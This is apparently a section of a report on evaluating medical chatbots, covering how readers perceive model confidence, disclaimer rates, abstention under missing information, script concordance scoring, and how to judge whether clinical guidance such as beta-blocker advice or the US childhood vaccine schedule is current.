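Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of a model's confidence reaches the reader. Participants read a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. The questions came from general exams and trivia, so the results may not carry over fully to medicine. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, taken from token probabilities that participants never saw. The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of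 about 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 and 0.78 for a version of GPT-4o. Participants' estimates reached only 0.59 to 0.60. Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy on the exam questions.

In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and varied the length of the explanations. Readers were more confident in answers that expressed more certainty, as they should be, but they were also more confident in answers with longer explanations, which did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A long answer can therefore seem more certain than a short one even when its claims are no stronger.

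Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings in which the wording happened to match the model's own confidence, and readers' calibration and discrimination both improved. However, readers' own answers to the exam questions did not become more accurate, because most of them lacked the knowledge to correct an answer they doubted. Patients who doubt an answer can at least ask a doctor or search further, and in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people reported searching more after a first-person hedge.

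Small changes in wording can also have a large effect on how often people rely on an AI's answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on the answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% with "I'm quite sure it's".

Newer findings are more mixed. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people fifteen chatbot answers about problems such as chest pain and heartburn. Participants tended to find the chatbot confident whether its phrasing was confident or tentative, and tone had little influence on them. Disclaimers made them more likely to seek a second opinion only in some scenarios. Participants trusted inaccurate answers less, by about two points on a seven-point scale, but 36% judged an inaccurate answer about a headache with disturbed vision to be accurate.

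These findings are weaker evidence than the earlier experiment. Denecke and Gabarron did not vary tone, accuracy and disclaimers independently, so they could not isolate the effect of each. They also judged the answers' accuracy without a clinician, and recorded what people said they would do rather than what they did. Still, the study suggests that people may miss a mildly tentative tone when they would notice a blunt "I'm not sure".

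Specific hedges may lead readers to check less for themselves. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), 192 people answered hard medical questions with help from a model that marked its uncertainty for the whole answer, for each step of its reasoning or for individual words. Those who saw it for each step relied on the markings and did less checking elsewhere, such as searching the internet or opening the links provided. That is sensible if the markings are accurate, but a model that marks the wrong step as doubtful could leave readers worse off than a general warning would.

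### How often chatbots add disclaimers

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, found that newer models include disclaimers in fewer of their medical answers. They asked each model 500 common health questions three times and looked for explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or could not give medical advice. The share of answers with such a statement fell from 26.3% for the one model from 2022 to 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

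The trend depends partly on which models represent each year. Among the 2024 models, Gemini 1.5 Flash included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2.5%. Disclaimers were also scarce where an error could be dangerous. Across all years, they appeared in 4.8% of answers about emergencies and 2.5% of those about drug safety, compared with 14.1% of those about symptoms and treatment.

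Sharma and colleagues report a similar fall in disclaimers for questions about medical images, from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure does not fit their own breakdown. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the four models from 2025, included disclaimers for 69% of chest X-rays and more than a quarter of mammograms and skin images, which would by itself bring the 2025 average to about 10%. Disclaimers on images became less common, but probably by less than reported.

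A later study seems to contradict the decline. For *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) collected 908 answers to real patients' questions from four models in July 2025, and 97% of the answers advised seeing a medical professional. The results differ largely because the two teams counted different things. Sharma and colleagues excluded advice to consult a doctor because it does not describe the model's limits. Reis and colleagues put disclaimers and referrals on one scale, from no disclaimer to advice to seek help urgently. Grok 3, which was in both studies, gave no explicit disclaimers in the first, but 89% of its answers in the second told the patient to see a doctor, in some cases urgently.

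The questions differed as well. Reis and colleagues included only patients with undiagnosed symptoms who had not yet seen anyone in person about them, and a referral is often the right advice for such patients. The models also gave stronger referrals for more urgent cases, which is more useful than repeating the same sentence every time. Graders disagreed even on this simple feature of an answer. When two physicians scored the same answers, their weighted kappa ranged from 0.58 to 0.76, depending on the model. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect.

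Definitions do not explain all the variation. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* used a definition close to that of Sharma and colleagues for questions about children's hip X-rays, and counted disclaimers in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers. The prompt can make a large difference. For questions about Kawasaki disease, a childhood illness that inflames the blood vessels, *Assessing large language models as assistive tools in medical consultations* reports rates of cautionary statements from 1.3% to 77.3%, depending on the model and the prompt. A percentage for how often chatbots warn people therefore means little without the definition and the prompt.

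Adding more disclaimers is also unlikely to make answers safer. A fixed disclaimer on every answer, like a constant 65% confidence, does not help readers tell good answers from bad ones. Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer in every medical answer, but adapted to the seriousness of the case. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* found almost no correlation between how often DeepSeek R1's answers to a case carried a disclaimer and how often they were potentially harmful. The comparison covered only ten invented cases, but it gives no reason to treat a disclaimer as a sign of risk.

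The same problem affects a widely reported test of consumer chatbots. Houston (2026) reported in *The Irish Times* article *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* that a fifth of the answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek were "highly problematic". The underlying *BMJ Open* paper covers 250 answers from February 2025 about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. The researchers worded the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, and acknowledge that this may have inflated the failure rate.

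Ticong (2026), in *Grok Had Highest Share of 'Highly Problematic' Health Answers*, lists how many of each chatbot's 50 answers included a caveat or recommended a medical expert: 44 for Gemini, 38 for DeepSeek, 37 for Grok, 32 for Meta AI and 28 for ChatGPT, or 72% of all the answers. Yet the publisher's press release, BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic*, describes confident answers with "few caveats or disclaimers". These descriptions could both be true if most of the caveats were general advice to see an expert, attached to claims that the chatbot stated without any doubt. Grok gave the most highly problematic answers of the five but had more caveats than ChatGPT, so a grader who gave credit for caveats alone would have scored Grok higher than ChatGPT.

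### True sentences that mislead

The *BMJ Open* researchers judged answers on more than the accuracy of their statements. They called an answer problematic if a layperson who followed it without professional guidance could plausibly end up with an ineffective treatment or be harmed. They also looked for false balance, which presents scientific and unscientific claims as if they had similar support. For example, "Some practitioners recommend vitamin C for cancer, while others prefer chemotherapy" is true but leaves the reader far too unsure about which treatment works.

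True sentences can also make a reader too sure. Suppose the chatbot tells the patient with an ejection fraction of 60%:

> A pooled analysis of recent trials found that beta-blockers after a heart attack cut the risk of death, another heart attack or heart failure by about a quarter.

Such an analysis exists, and a grader who looked it up would find that figure. But the analysis covers only patients with a mildly reduced ejection fraction, and the pooled trials showed no clear benefit for patients like her. The chatbot's answer is misleading because it leaves out who the result applies to.

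An answer is misleadingly confident if it would leave a typical reader more certain of something than the evidence warrants, even if every sentence is true. Overclaiming is the obvious cause, but omissions and length can have the same effect. Even careful authors mislead readers this way. EBSCO's editors objected to the abstract of the Norwegian and Danish trial because its wording, though accurate, could lead a reader to conclude that the drug had saved lives.

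Graders therefore have to decide whether to score the sentence or the belief a reader forms from it. Sentences are easier to score fairly, because two graders can check the same claim against the same trial, whereas beliefs vary from reader to reader. It would hardly be fair to penalize a chatbot for every misreading of "rare". Physicians are also poorly placed to guess what patients will believe. A cardiologist who reads the quarter figure may recall that it applies to patients with a mildly reduced ejection fraction, and so may not notice that the chatbot omitted this.

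But patients act on what they believe, and a grader who checks sentences one at a time cannot see what the answer leaves out. For answers meant for patients, a grader needs to check the claims and then ask what this particular patient would conclude from them. Researchers can test the second part on laypeople instead of having a physician guess, much as Steyvers and colleagues did when they asked readers for a probability. After reading the chatbot's answer, for example, participants could estimate how many of 100 patients like this one would avoid death, a heart attack or heart failure by taking the drug. Judging by the trials, the correct number is close to zero. If most participants answered 25, the chatbot would have misled them even if its sentence was accurate.

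## Ambiguous clinical situations: missing facts and unsettled questions

The right answer to a patient's question can be uncertain because the chatbot lacks a fact about the patient, or because medicine has no agreed answer. "It depends" is true in both cases, but the patient needs different help in each.

Reducible uncertainty, such as that caused by the heart attack patient's missing ejection fraction, would disappear with more information about the patient or the question. Irreducible uncertainty remains even when the chatbot has every fact about the case. Suppose a man with an ejection fraction of 60% has taken a beta-blocker for three years without side effects and asks whether he can stop. His file is complete, but the ABYSS and SMART-DECISION trials reached different conclusions about stopping. No further test on this man would settle the question, but another large trial might, so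 the uncertainty is irreducible only relative to current research.

| Situation | Suitable response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The patient can supply the missing fact | Ask for it | "Do you know your ejection fraction?" |
| The fact is not at hand, but only a few answers are possible | Answer conditionally | "At 50% or more there is no clear benefit. At 40 to 49% there probably is." |
| The facts are complete, but the evidence is divided | Say that the question is unsettled, and why | "Two trials of stopping the drug reached different results." |
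| The fact is unavailable, and a wrong guess could do harm | Abstain, and say who can help | "I can't tell you whether to take another tablet without knowing which drug it is. A pharmacist can identify it." |
| Delay could be dangerous | Tell the patient to act at once | "Call an ambulance now." |

Abstention means declining to answer, or saying that the available information is not enough to give an answer. It suits fewer cases than it may seem. A model that abstained whenever experts disagreed would leave out the two trials, which the man could use in deciding with his doctor.

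Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, turn similar distinctions into scores from 1 to 5. False certainty about an ambiguous case scores 1, and a generic "please consult a doctor" scores 2. An answer that identifies the source of the uncertainty scores 3. To score 5, it must also separate what is established from what is probable or unresolved and, where relevant, suggest a way to reduce the uncertainty or explain why that isn't currently possible. A separate score covers the questions a model asks. A model that misses an essential question scores at most 2, however many others it asks. Jiang and colleagues had not yet tested whether graders can apply the rubric consistently.

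Urgency changes the order in which a good reply does these things. Suppose a woman writes that she had a heart attack four months ago and stopped her beta-blocker three days ago because it made her tired. Her heart has been racing on and off since last night, and she asks whether to start the drug again. She doesn't give her ejection fraction or say whether she has chest pain or feels faint. Even with those facts, cardiologists might disagree about whether she needs the drug long term. The racing heart could be harmless or a dangerous rhythm.

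If the chatbot asks all its questions first, it may delay urgent care. It could instead begin by telling her to call an ambulance now if she has chest pain, trouble breathing or faintness, so that she can act without waiting for another message. The reply should then tell her to speak to a doctor today even if she has none of these symptoms. It can address her ejection fraction and the divided evidence last.

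A grader could easily mark this reply down for saying so little about the trials. The rubric's top score for handling an emergency requires an unambiguous instruction, without hedging that could affect care, but the top score for uncertainty requires a careful account of what is unresolved. Jiang and colleagues also have graders flag safety-critical errors separately, so a good discussion of the evidence cannot make up for a missing warning.

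### Deleting a fact

To test on a large scale how models handle ambiguity, researchers usually alter exam questions that have known answers. They can delete a fact from the case, add vague wording or remove the correct option.

Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, deleted one fact from each of about 2,000 questions. Half came from MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions, and half from AMBOSS, a commercial question bank. GPT-4.1-mini listed the key facts in each question, chose the one whose removal would make the answer hardest to find, and rewrote the question without it. Models then answered each question with and without that fact, and with and without an extra option to abstain.

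On the AMBOSS questions, none of the four OpenAI models ever abstained. When GPT-4.1 answered without first writing out its reasoning, it was right on 76% of the complete questions and 60% of those with a missing fact. The deleted facts therefore mattered, but the model could still often infer or guess the answer.

Some small open models abstained far more, but not always because a fact was missing. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 45% of the questions with a missing fact, but also on 37% of the complete ones. Giving it the option to abstain cut its accuracy on complete questions from 45% to 34%. A grader who saw only its abstention rate on questions with a missing fact would greatly overestimate how well the model noticed gaps.

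Human annotators checked 49 of the altered questions and decided that a clinician would hold back on 38 of them, for example by asking for more information or ordering a test. In the Qwen answers they compared, the model abstained on only 5 of those 38, and on 2 of the other 11. The prompt may partly explain why it abstained so rarely. It encouraged guessing by telling the models that one option was correct and that they should "make your best effort and select the correct answer".

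Machcha and colleagues also report that offering the option to abstain raised uncertainty far more than deleting a fact did. They measured uncertainty with conformal prediction, which produces a set of options chosen to contain the correct one at least 90% of the time. A larger set means more uncertainty, but adding an option also raises the maximum set size. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o-mini's average set grew by exactly one option, from 5.71 to 6.71, so the increase may not reflect more doubt about the medicine.

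### Adding vague wording or removing the answer

In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) used the other two methods on 500 questions from MedMCQA, the Indian exam set. In one experiment, they added a note to each question. The notes ranged from a remark that some details might be incomplete to a warning that the information might not support a certain diagnosis. In the other experiment, they replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer".

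Their main safety measure is the unsafe confident error rate:

Unsafe confident error rate = wrong answers with stated confidence above 80% / all questions

This rate counts only the errors most likely to mislead someone, unlike expected calibration error. The first three columns of figures give the rate, and the last shows how often each model abstained once the correct option was removed.

| Model | Original question | Strongest warning added | Correct option removed | Abstained when correct option removed |
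|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.4% | 2.8% | 18.6% | 19.2% |
| GPT-4o | 18.0% | 13.0% | 42.8% | 38.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.8% | 16.2% | 42.4% | 36.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 22.2% | 21.2% | 82.8% | 15.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 49.8% | 49.2% | 76.0% | 23.8% |

One of the paper's figures for Llama must be wrong. The paper reports that Llama answered 82.8% of the questions wrongly with high confidence, but that it chose a wrong option on only 79.8% of them.

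Tahermazandarani and colleagues read their first experiment too harshly when they conclude that models do not adjust for warnings about uncertainty. The warning notes removed no information, so the questions stayed as answerable as before, and accuracy hardly changed. A model that is right just as often need not become less confident. Even so, unsafe errors fell by more than a quarter for GPT-4o and about a third for GPT-4o-mini.

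The second experiment is more worrying. GPT-5 chose a wrong option on 81% of the questions, although its average confidence fell from 81% to 69%. GPT-4o abstained twice as often, but it was highly confident in about 69% of its wrong answers, compared with 23% for GPT-5. A patient who saw only the answers would be better off with GPT-4o, but GPT-5 might be safer for one who also saw the confidence figures. GPT-5's 23% depends on the cutoff for high confidence, since its usual confidence was close to 80%. GPT-5 is the newest model in either study, and companies have released several stronger ones since.

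Removing the correct answer from an exam question creates an artificial kind of ambiguity. If a question describes a patient fully but the correct drug is missing from the list, a doctor would say "none of these". The test offers only "insufficient information", which is false because the question includes all the facts. A model that rejects this option may be taking it literally. Tahermazandarani and colleagues acknowledge that their added wording may not reflect the uncertainty of real practice, and that multiple-choice questions are a limited setting.

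The test is still useful because patients sometimes ask questions whose options are all wrong. A patient might ask whether to halve her beta-blocker dose or take it every other day, when she should do neither without talking to her doctor. However a model interprets the wording, it should be less confident once the right answer is removed, but Llama's average confidence rose from 91% to at least 96%. Deleting a fact is closer to clinical practice, since patients often leave things out, and clinicians can check whether the missing fact matters.

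Studies of diagnosis with limited information have had mixed results. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* reports that 21 models were improving at diagnosis from comprehensive information but still did poorly at listing the possible diagnoses when information was lacking. Brodeur and colleagues, writing in *Science* in April 2026, found that a model outperformed physicians. According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, the model identified the correct diagnosis in 67.1% of cases and physicians in 50.0 to 55.3%, and its lead was greatest when the least information was available. Both findings can be true, because doctors also find such cases hard. But a model that guesses better than a doctor may still be worse at recognising when to ask a question rather than guess.

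### When every sample agrees

A system that abstains whenever repeated samples disagree would still miss errors that the model makes every time. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, measured how often that happens with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by sampling eight answers to each question. All eight answers agreed on 746 MedQA questions and were wrong on 100 of them (13.4%). On MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. The eight answers all came from one model, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among eight independent doctors.

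To catch these errors, Wang and colleagues had the system search for documents that might contradict each unanimous answer, then asked the model again with those documents included. Across three sets of questions, the majority answer changed in 14.0 to 26.5% of the cases where it had been wrong, and in 3.3 to 5.5% of those where it had been right. In a control test on MedQA, telling the model to play devil's advocate without the documents changed no answers, so the documents caused the changes.

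Most of the shared errors persisted after this challenge. Wang and colleagues combined the challenge with a check of whether the eight explanations supported one another, and set a threshold below which the system would abstain. Abstaining on 45% of the unanimous MedQA questions lowered the error rate only modestly, from 13.4% on all of them to 9.0% on those the system still answered.

Unanimous samples can also mislead when a clinical question is unsettled. For example, a model might give the same answer in all eight samples, that a patient with a preserved ejection fraction doesn't need a beta-blocker, even though cardiologists disagree about this.

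### The script concordance test

The tests described so far score each question against one correct response, even if that response is to abstain. Medical educators have a different format, the script concordance test, which incorporates experts' disagreement into the scoring. *Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) explains how to write one. The writer describes a short case that even experts cannot fully resolve, because facts are missing, several options are defensible, or the literature has no consensus. Each question proposes a diagnosis, investigation or treatment, adds a new finding, and asks how the finding changes the proposal on a scale from −2 to +2. Zero means the finding makes no difference, not "I don't know", so the format tests how people weigh evidence and gives them no way to abstain.

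Suppose a test question describes a patient who has just had a heart attack, and you are thinking of starting a beta-blocker. You then learn that the ejection fraction is 60%, and you have to rate how useful the drug now seems. Ten cardiologists answer the same question separately. Each rating earns credit equal to the number of cardiologists who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular rating.

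| Rating | Votes | Calculation | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2, useless | 1 | 1/6 | 0.17 |
| −1, less useful | 6 | 6/6 | 1 |
| 0, no more or less useful | 3 | 3/6 | 0.5 |
| +1 or +2, useful or very useful | 0 | 0/6 | 0 |

The three who chose zero might be following the American advice to start the drug regardless of ejection fraction. The ten cardiologists would average only 0.77 on this question, so a perfect score is not a realistic target for a model or a doctor.

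Experts can also disagree because a question is badly written. In *Online clinical reasoning assessment with the Script Concordance test*, 26 urologists took a test and then flagged questions they found confusing or irrelevant. The researchers dropped 18 questions and kept 97.

In a 2025 *NEJM AI* study, McCoy and colleagues gave ten language models 750 script concordance questions. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* reports that OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o at 63.9%, o1-preview at 58.2%, DeepSeek R1 at 55.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview at 52.1%. The researchers compared the models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians. The models matched or beat the students on several exams but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians.

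The models chose the extreme ratings too often and tended to treat unimportant findings as important. In *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds*, McCoy told The Gateway that models were especially bad at ignoring irrelevant findings. About 30% of the questions contained one, and the models treated it as meaningful roughly 90% of the time.

PcMED Project suggests that training models to reason step by step may make them less flexible under uncertainty. An earlier version of the study, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, offers some support, because the reasoning model o1-preview scored below GPT-4o. But o3, also a reasoning model, came first in the final study.

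The extreme ratings may partly reflect how people use the scale. Lubarsky and colleagues (2018), in *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores*, note that test takers tend to avoid the ends of the scale, and ask whether test takers see any real difference between +1 and +2. If panel members do the same, a model that chooses +2 loses credit even when it judged the finding correctly. *Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region* cites a proposal by Lineberry and colleagues to use three points instead of five. A three-point scale would stop penalising extreme ratings in the right direction, but a model would still lose credit for treating an irrelevant finding as important.

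A more basic objection is that the scoring rewards conformity. Custers (2018), in *The script concordance test*, points out that test takers lose points for agreeing with a minority of the experts. In the invented question, the cardiologist who chose "useless" would earn 0.17 even if a later trial proved the choice right. Test takers might also raise their scores by choosing ratings strategically instead of using their knowledge.

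One reply is that an ordinary answer key, which credits only the majority's answer, would give no points to the three cardiologists who followed the American guideline. Test designers can also check whether people earn their points by sound reasoning. Wan, Tor and Hudson (2020), in *Examining response process validity of script concordance testing*, had 209 medical students explain their ratings in writing and compared the explanations with the experts' reasoning. This comparison can expose lucky guesses, but it still depends on the experts being right.

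*Pain Management in Older Adults*, which describes a 2026 test on pain treatment, states that the test's scores measure agreement with the pooled opinion of an expert panel, not with an outside standard. That may be the best standard available for an unsettled question, but the panel's votes, like any answer key, can go out of date.

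## What makes clinical knowledge current

As with beta-blockers, whether a recommendation is current depends on the date, the place and the authority. It is current only if, by that date, the authority had put it into effect for that place and had not replaced, narrowed or withdrawn it. A grader who doesn't specify all three may find that "Is this current?" has several answers.

Some authorities publish a rule for when their advice lapses. The *2016 AHA/ACC Guideline on the Management of Patients With Lower Extremity Peripheral Artery Disease* states that joint guidelines from the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association are current until the two organizations update, revise or supersede them. Under this rule, the 2016 guideline was still current in April 2024, when it was more than seven years old, and its replacement came out the next month.

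Being current is therefore different from being recent. *Finding a needle in a haystack*, a search for guidelines on the psychological care of cancer patients, rejected more guidelines for going ten years without revision than for any other reason. That filter is sensible for someone who wants advice based on recent research, but an old guideline may still be the latest from the body that wrote it. Conversely, the 2025 beta-blocker trials are newer than the American guideline but are not themselves recommendations.

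A true clinical statement can also be out of date. Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, give the example of sacituzumab govitecan, a drug for advanced bladder and urinary tract cancer. In 2024 the European urology guideline advised doctors to consider it after other treatments had failed, and noted that tumours had shrunk in 27% of patients. The 2025 edition dropped the recommendation after the drug lost its US approval for this cancer. A chatbot that still quotes the 27% is reporting a real trial result, but the guideline no longer recommends the drug.

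Finally, an answer can agree with a guideline and still be out of date. Some thyroid cancers invade nearby organs, and surgeons cannot fully remove them. Under the last 2024 version of the main US cancer guideline, a doctor could reasonably wait for a radioactive iodine scan before choosing a treatment for these cancers. The first 2025 version added that immediate radiotherapy or drug treatment may be best. An answer that recommends waiting for the scan could match the 2024 version and still delay treatment.

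### How long recommendations last

*Validity of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality Clinical Practice Guidelines* (Shekelle et al., 2001) examined 17 US government guidelines that were still in circulation. The researchers surveyed the original panel members and searched for newer evidence. Seven guidelines needed a major update, six needed a minor one, three were still valid, and the researchers reached no conclusion on the last. They estimated that a tenth of guidelines were out of date after 3.6 years and half after 5.8 years.

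An outdated guideline can still contain good advice, so it is more useful to track individual recommendations. Neuman, Goldstein and colleagues (2014) checked 619 recommendations of the strongest class from 11 American cardiology guidelines against the next version of each guideline. The societies had kept 80.0%, weakened or reversed 9.2%, and left out 10.8%. An omitted recommendation wasn't necessarily wrong, since a committee may drop one because it has become obvious or belongs in another document. The share kept ranged from 15% to 94% between guidelines, although the lowest figure has a very wide margin of error (2 to 45%).

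Recommendations with better evidence behind them lasted longer. The societies kept 90.5% of those based on several randomised trials, compared with 73.7% of those based on opinion.

During the pandemic this pattern reversed. In *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations*, McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues (2024) followed 1,182 recommendations from NICE, which issues national clinical guidelines in England. The guidelines were "living", meaning that staff revised them whenever important evidence appeared. The median recommendation lasted 739 days, and the median drug recommendation only 335. Treatment recommendations based on quantitative studies lasted a median of 205 days, compared with 354 for those based on the committee's consensus. This is probably because a question with several trials behind it is usually settled in an established field, whereas in a new disease the first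 trials appear on questions where more trials are on the way.

McFarlane and colleagues counted a recommendation as updated when NICE reviewed new evidence for it, even if the wording stayed the same, so the 739-day figure does not exactly measure how long the advice was right.

Guidelines also change at different rates within a specialty. Huang and colleagues had experts compare existing test questions based on 2024 US cancer guidelines with the latest versions of those guidelines. For liver cancer, whose guideline changes one to three times a year, 92.2% of the questions still matched. For the most common type of lung cancer, whose guideline changes four to six times a year, only 43.8% did. A chatbot that followed the newest lung guideline would be marked wrong on more than half of the lung cancer questions.

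### When the rule changes and the patient does not

New trials can contradict a guideline that is still in force, as with beta-blockers. Otto, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *2025 Methodology Manual and Policies of the ACC/AHA Joint Committee*, acknowledge concerns that guidelines take so long to publish that they miss recent trials. *Developing the Society of Obstetric Medicine Australia and New Zealand (SOMANZ) Hypertension in Pregnancy Guideline 2023* reports that data on one set of blood tests were changing even as the guideline came out. The guideline's developers expected some of their advice to need updating within two years, but lacked steady funding for frequent revisions.

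In such cases a grader should credit an answer that reports both the guideline and the newer evidence, as the conditional answer about beta-blockers does.

Newer advice from one medical society does not supersede older advice from another. *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines* applies the same principle, counting a reversal only when a society advises against something it used to recommend. American and European cardiologists can therefore give different advice on beta-blockers, and both can be current. Which advice applies usually depends on the patient's country. If the patient hasn't named a country, the chatbot can ask or say whose guideline it is using.

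Cancer staging shows how a diagnosis can change without any new fact about the patient. Doctors stage a cancer by the tumour's size and spread, following a manual from the American Joint Committee on Cancer. Huang and colleagues give the example of a 3.5 cm lung tumour that has spread to several groups of lymph nodes in the middle of the chest, on the same side as the tumour, but no further. This was stage IIIA until 1 January 2025, when a new edition of the manual separated spread to one group of these nodes from spread to several, making the same cancer stage IIIB.

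The label matters because it can change the treatment. Stage IIIA may point towards drug treatment followed by surgery, while IIIB more often points towards chemotherapy with radiotherapy. Huang and colleagues warn that an outdated stage could expose a patient to a chest operation that does not help. The patient's outlook, however, does not change with the new label. Older survival statistics for "stage IIIB" describe people with more advanced disease, so a chatbot that used them would be describing the wrong group.

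Such changes probably affect few patients at a time. In the same researchers' test of 1,992 staging cases, the rules behind about 60% of the cases had changed in at least three successive revisions, but only 2.5% of the cases would be staged differently under an earlier rule.

Some clinical questions should be answered by the standards of an earlier date. Suppose a man writes that his doctor put him on a beta-blocker for life in 2010, after a heart attack that left his heart pumping normally, and asks whether this was a mistake. It was not one by the standards of 2010, and it would be unfair for a chatbot to judge the doctor by trials from 2025. Whether he should still take the drug depends on current evidence. He may well ask both questions in one message, so the reply has to apply the standards of both dates, and a grader whose answer key has only one "current" answer could mark half of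 the reply wrong.

### The US childhood vaccine schedule

In all these cases, each authority's recommendation is clear, but in 2025 and 2026 it became difficult to tell what each authority recommended for childhood vaccines in the United States. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, and the American Academy of Pediatrics, the professional society for children's doctors, had long endorsed the same schedule.

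They diverged after the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., replaced the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines. In September 2025 the new members advised against giving children under four a combined vaccine for measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox, and postponed a vote on hepatitis B (Lee, 2025, *The Childhood Vaccine Schedule May Soon Change*). A chatbot could easily misreport this by telling parents that the committee opposed measles vaccination, when toddlers can get the same protection from separate injections.

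In January 2026 the CDC revised the whole childhood vaccine schedule, modelling it on Denmark's. It stopped recommending some vaccines for every child, including those against flu and rotavirus (a common cause of severe diarrhoea in babies), and left the decision to parents and doctors. The American Academy of Pediatrics kept recommending both for all children. It also sued, along with other groups, and in March a federal court halted the revision, according to Techdirt's *U.S. District Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against RFK, HHS* (2026). The government appealed.

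In June, President Trump signed an executive order that recommended fewer vaccines for most children and urged parents and doctors to space them out (Law360, *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule*). Appeal judges also doubted the legal basis for the March ruling that suspended Kennedy's appointments to the committee (Law360, *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*). By late September, the CDC had stopped making decisions on vaccine recommendations (Stobbe, 2026, *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy*).

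Law360's *State Coalition Can Pursue Challenge To HHS Vax Overhaul* reports that a judge in California let a group of states continue their own case against the cuts. The states argue that the federal change could force them to adjust their laws, so the vaccine rules that apply to a child may depend on the state as well as the country.

New findings about the vaccines do not seem to have caused the split. Techdirt, which is openly hostile to Kennedy, found no indication that the January revision came from his committee, and reports that it bypassed the usual scientific review. The public justification was that Denmark, a comparable rich country, vaccinates against fewer diseases. A Danish official replied that Denmark has free health care for everyone and fewer serious cases of the diseases it leaves out. A schedule can suit one country and not another even when both rely on the same trials,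 so Denmark's choice is weak evidence of what suits American children.

What should a grader accept as current guidance, then? It depends on what the parent asked.

| Parent's question in December 2026 | What a grader should accept |
|---|---|
| "What does the Academy of Pediatrics recommend?" | The Academy's schedule, with its date |
| "What does the CDC recommend?" | The schedule from before January, with a note that a court halted the revision and the government appealed |
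| "Did our doctor follow the CDC's schedule in February?" | An answer based on the January revision, which the court had not yet halted |
| "Which vaccines should my baby have?" | An answer that says where the Academy and the government differ, and why |

The answer about the CDC is the least certain, because it assumes that halting the revision leaves the earlier schedule standing and that no later ruling has changed this. A grader would need to check both assumptions on the day of grading. The parent asks which vaccines her baby should have, without asking about a particular authority. An answer based only on the Academy's schedule would be sound medical advice, but it would not prepare her for a different list on a government website.

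### Is the latest official guidance the right standard?

The simplest rule for a grader is to mark an answer right if it matches the latest official guidance. The argument for this rule has four premises:

1. One official body has the final say on each clinical question.
2. That body's latest document shows what is in force.
3. The guidance in force reflects the best available evidence.
4. The guidance fits the patient who is asking.

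If all four hold, an answer that departs from the guidance is wrong. Each premise is often true, and each can fail.

No single body has the final say on American childhood vaccines, or on beta-blockers for a patient who doesn't say where she lives. A test designer can make grading fairer by naming an authority in the question, but real patients leave the choice of authority to the chatbot.

The latest document may not be the one in force. A court can suspend a vaccine schedule that is still the agency's newest, and a staging manual can be published months before it takes effect. After June 2026, "the latest official guidance" on childhood vaccines could even be read literally to mean the president's order, which few doctors would accept as a clinical standard.

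The premise about evidence is the one most likely to fail in ordinary practice. Borges do Nascimento, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolutionary analysis of evidence and recommendations in STEMI clinical practice guidelines*, examined 2,139 American and European recommendations on treating a major type of heart attack in hospital, published between 1990 and 2023. Only 17.7% rested on high-quality evidence. Even in the strongest class of recommendations, about 70% rested on moderate or low-quality evidence. A recommendation based on weak evidence can still be right, and a committee that has studied the question for months will usually judge it better than a grader with ten minutes. Neuman and colleagues' results support some trust in committees, since the societies weakened or reversed fewer than a tenth of their strongest recommendations at the next revision. But a grader who assumes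 that advice is true because it matches the guideline will sometimes penalise a chatbot for correct advice that the committee has not yet adopted.

The guidance may also not fit the patient. Otto and colleagues write that the American heart guidelines are meant to meet the needs of "most patients in most circumstances" and do not replace clinical judgement. A chatbot that warns a patient with severe asthma about beta-blockers may be right to depart from the general advice.

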